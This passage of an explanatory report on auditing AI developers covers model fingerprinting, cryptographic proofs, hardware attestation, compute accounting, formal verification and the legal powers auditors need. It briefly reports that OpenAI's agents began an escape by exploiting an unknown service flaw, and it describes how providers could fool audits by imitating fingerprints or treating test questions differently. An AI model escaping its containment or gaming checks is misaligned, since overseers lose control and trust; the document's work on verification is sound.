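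Those rates are good enough for choosing which companies to investigate, but not for deciding which to punish. Suppose a regulator tested 100 services, of which five were cheating. At a detection rate of 69% and a false alarm rate of 6.9%, it would catch three or four of the cheaters and wrongly flag six or seven honest services, so about two-thirds of its accusations would be false. Repeating the test would remove false alarms due to chance, but probably not those caused by an unusual, legitimate configuration.

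Auditors can question a model of any size. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds fingerprints of 16 models, including Claude and GPT models, from their answers. A reliable original for comparison is harder to get for a closed model because only the developer can supply one, whereas anyone can download and run an open model. An auditor who had kept access to the audited version of a closed model could use that as the original.

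Most of this research concerns resellers that charge for an expensive model and secretly use a cheaper one, but the methods could also help settle disputes about developers. For example, outsiders could have compared the answers of Google's updated Deep Think with those of Gemini 3 Pro and, once it was released a week later, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A match with the newer model would have supported the suspicion that Google had released it early. The result might still have been unclear, because Deep Think reasons for longer and so would answer differently even if it ran on the same model.

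A dishonest company can also prepare for the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites a demonstration in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that providers can escape detection by substituting models at random or by treating known test questions differently, much as Volkswagen's software did with emissions tests. Auditors can make their tests harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts and questions that resemble normal traffic.

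### Cryptographic proofs and secure chips

Cryptography could give a firmer answer than statistics. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. If a company publishes the hash of its model's weights, an auditor can confirm that the copy being examined is the same file. This takes little computation even for the largest models. But the hash can't show which file the company uses to answer its customers.

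With a cryptographic proof of inference, a company can prove mathematically that the weights with the published hash produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge version reveals nothing else about the weights, so the company can keep them secret. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so a company could perhaps do this for a few randomly chosen answers, but not for all the traffic of a large chatbot. Similar proofs could cover how a company trained a model. Brundage and colleagues include such "proof of training" in AAL-3, which they consider at least very difficult today.

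Hardware attestation replaces most of that mathematics with trust in a chip. The manufacturer builds in a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a statement of which software and weights it has loaded. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash in the statement with the audited model's hash. If the company loads different weights, the hashes don't match. The chip can also keep data encrypted in a protected area called an enclave, so that the auditor never sees the weights and the company never sees the test questions. Hiding the questions would keep the company from training its next model to pass the same test.

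Attestation has worked in a small trial. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tested it on Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. A frontier service runs on many thousands of chips and changes constantly, so the trial is weak evidence that attestation would work for one.

Attestation also depends on the chip being genuine. At AAL-4, auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. A valid signature covers only the chip that produced it, so a company could let the auditor verify a thousand chips running the approved model while running something else on another thousand.

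### Finding undisclosed models

To rule that out, an auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing power. A company with 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its records account for only 2 × 10^26, the missing 1.1 × 10^26 or so would be enough to train an undisclosed model above the American threshold. The chips may have been idle or processing customers' requests, but the auditor would know to ask about the missing operations.

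In *Regulating AI Development*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) doubts that anyone can verify AI development from outside. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, but training an AI model leaves no such trace. He writes that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast.

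He is probably right about a model of that size. But training it on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, by a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter for each piece of text). That is about a sixteenth of the American threshold of 10^26 and also below the European one. Training a model above the American threshold takes a very large number of chips running for months. Few companies have that many chips, and an auditor could compare their records with those of chip suppliers, data centers and electricity companies.

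Koonin's argument is also mainly about restraining development worldwide. He accepts that domestic oversight can create transparency and accountability for companies a country can reach, which is all the frontier laws are meant to do. His argument is stronger against AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues think might one day help verify agreements between the United States and China.

### Mathematical proofs about software

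For conventional software, a checker can sometimes use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. This is better than a test result because a proof can cover every possible input, while ordinary testing tries only some of them. Even a 100-byte file has about 10^241 possible versions, too many for anyone to test.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code, nearly all by hand, according to *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). That essay predicted there would be "no more excuse for not verifying software" if the cost fell by another factor of two or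 three.

In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs for 123 widely used open-source libraries. They began with existing "fuzz tests," which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the program wouldn't crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The work covered 239 of these test programs and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests missed.

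The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Outsiders can rerun the checker without trusting either Claude or Anthropic, which makes this unusually good evidence. People still have to read the specification, which states exactly what the proof establishes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project on the encryption software behind the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. An error in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless.

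Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than writing the proofs. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but a well-known attack supports their point. In 2024 an attacker hid a back door in xz, a common compression tool. AI agents have since helped prove that parts of its code use memory safely. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) notes that the attacker exploited the process for building and releasing the software, so this kind of proof wouldn't have prevented the attack.

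The comparison with seL4 also exaggerates how far costs have fallen, because the seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the October proofs show only that a program doesn't crash. The October proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time, but many of an AI company's services do several things at once. They assume a simplified RISC-V processor, a type that few data centers use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, has since announced a proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are far more common.

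Even so, AI developers now have a weaker case for saying that verifying their conventional software costs too much. They depend on this software to isolate models during tests, restrict access to weights and record what agents do. OpenAI's agents began their escape by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service. A proof could have ruled out that flaw only if it covered the right property, and OpenAI hasn't shown that a proof would have done so. But a regulator could reasonably ask a developer to prove basic properties of its most important safeguards or explain why it can't.

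### Why a model's behavior is harder to prove

*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) explains that a formal proof needs an exact property, a model of the program, and assumptions about the environment where the program runs. The arithmetic a large neural network performs is simple to describe, but the property is hard to state. For example, "never helps anyone make a biological weapon" has no exact definition, because the same answer about growing bacteria could help a student or a terrorist.

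Even with an exact definition, a proof might not be possible. Programmers write conventional code in steps that have a purpose, such as checking that a file is short enough before copying it, and a proof can follow those steps. A neural network's behavior comes from billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers can prove narrow properties of small networks, but no known method can prove properties of a frontier model's overall behavior.

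Proofs can still cover the software around the model. A developer might prove that every request passes through a safety filter before it reaches the model. But if the filter is a neural network, the proof can't show that it recognizes every dangerous request. An auditor has to test the filter to find out how often it fails.

### What the law has to supply

All of these methods need the company's cooperation. An outsider can question a public model without permission, but only the company can hand over its weights, logs and computing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This works only if someone cares about the auditor's opinion. The EU has a stronger power, since it can fine a provider for refusing access. California's SB 53 has no equivalent for testing models.

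The law also has to define a violation. Suppose a test shows that a developer answers a tenth of its customers' requests with an unaudited model. That might be a serious deception or a routine trial of an update, and no statistical method can distinguish the two. A rule could require developers to keep a dated record of every model and configuration they use, and to tell the auditor before changing one. The auditor could then compare the test result with the record.

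Finally, a company has to lose more by refusing a check than by accepting it. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, which is also the maximum Illinois fine for a first violation. A company that expected the auditor to find something damaging might therefore prefer to pay the fine.
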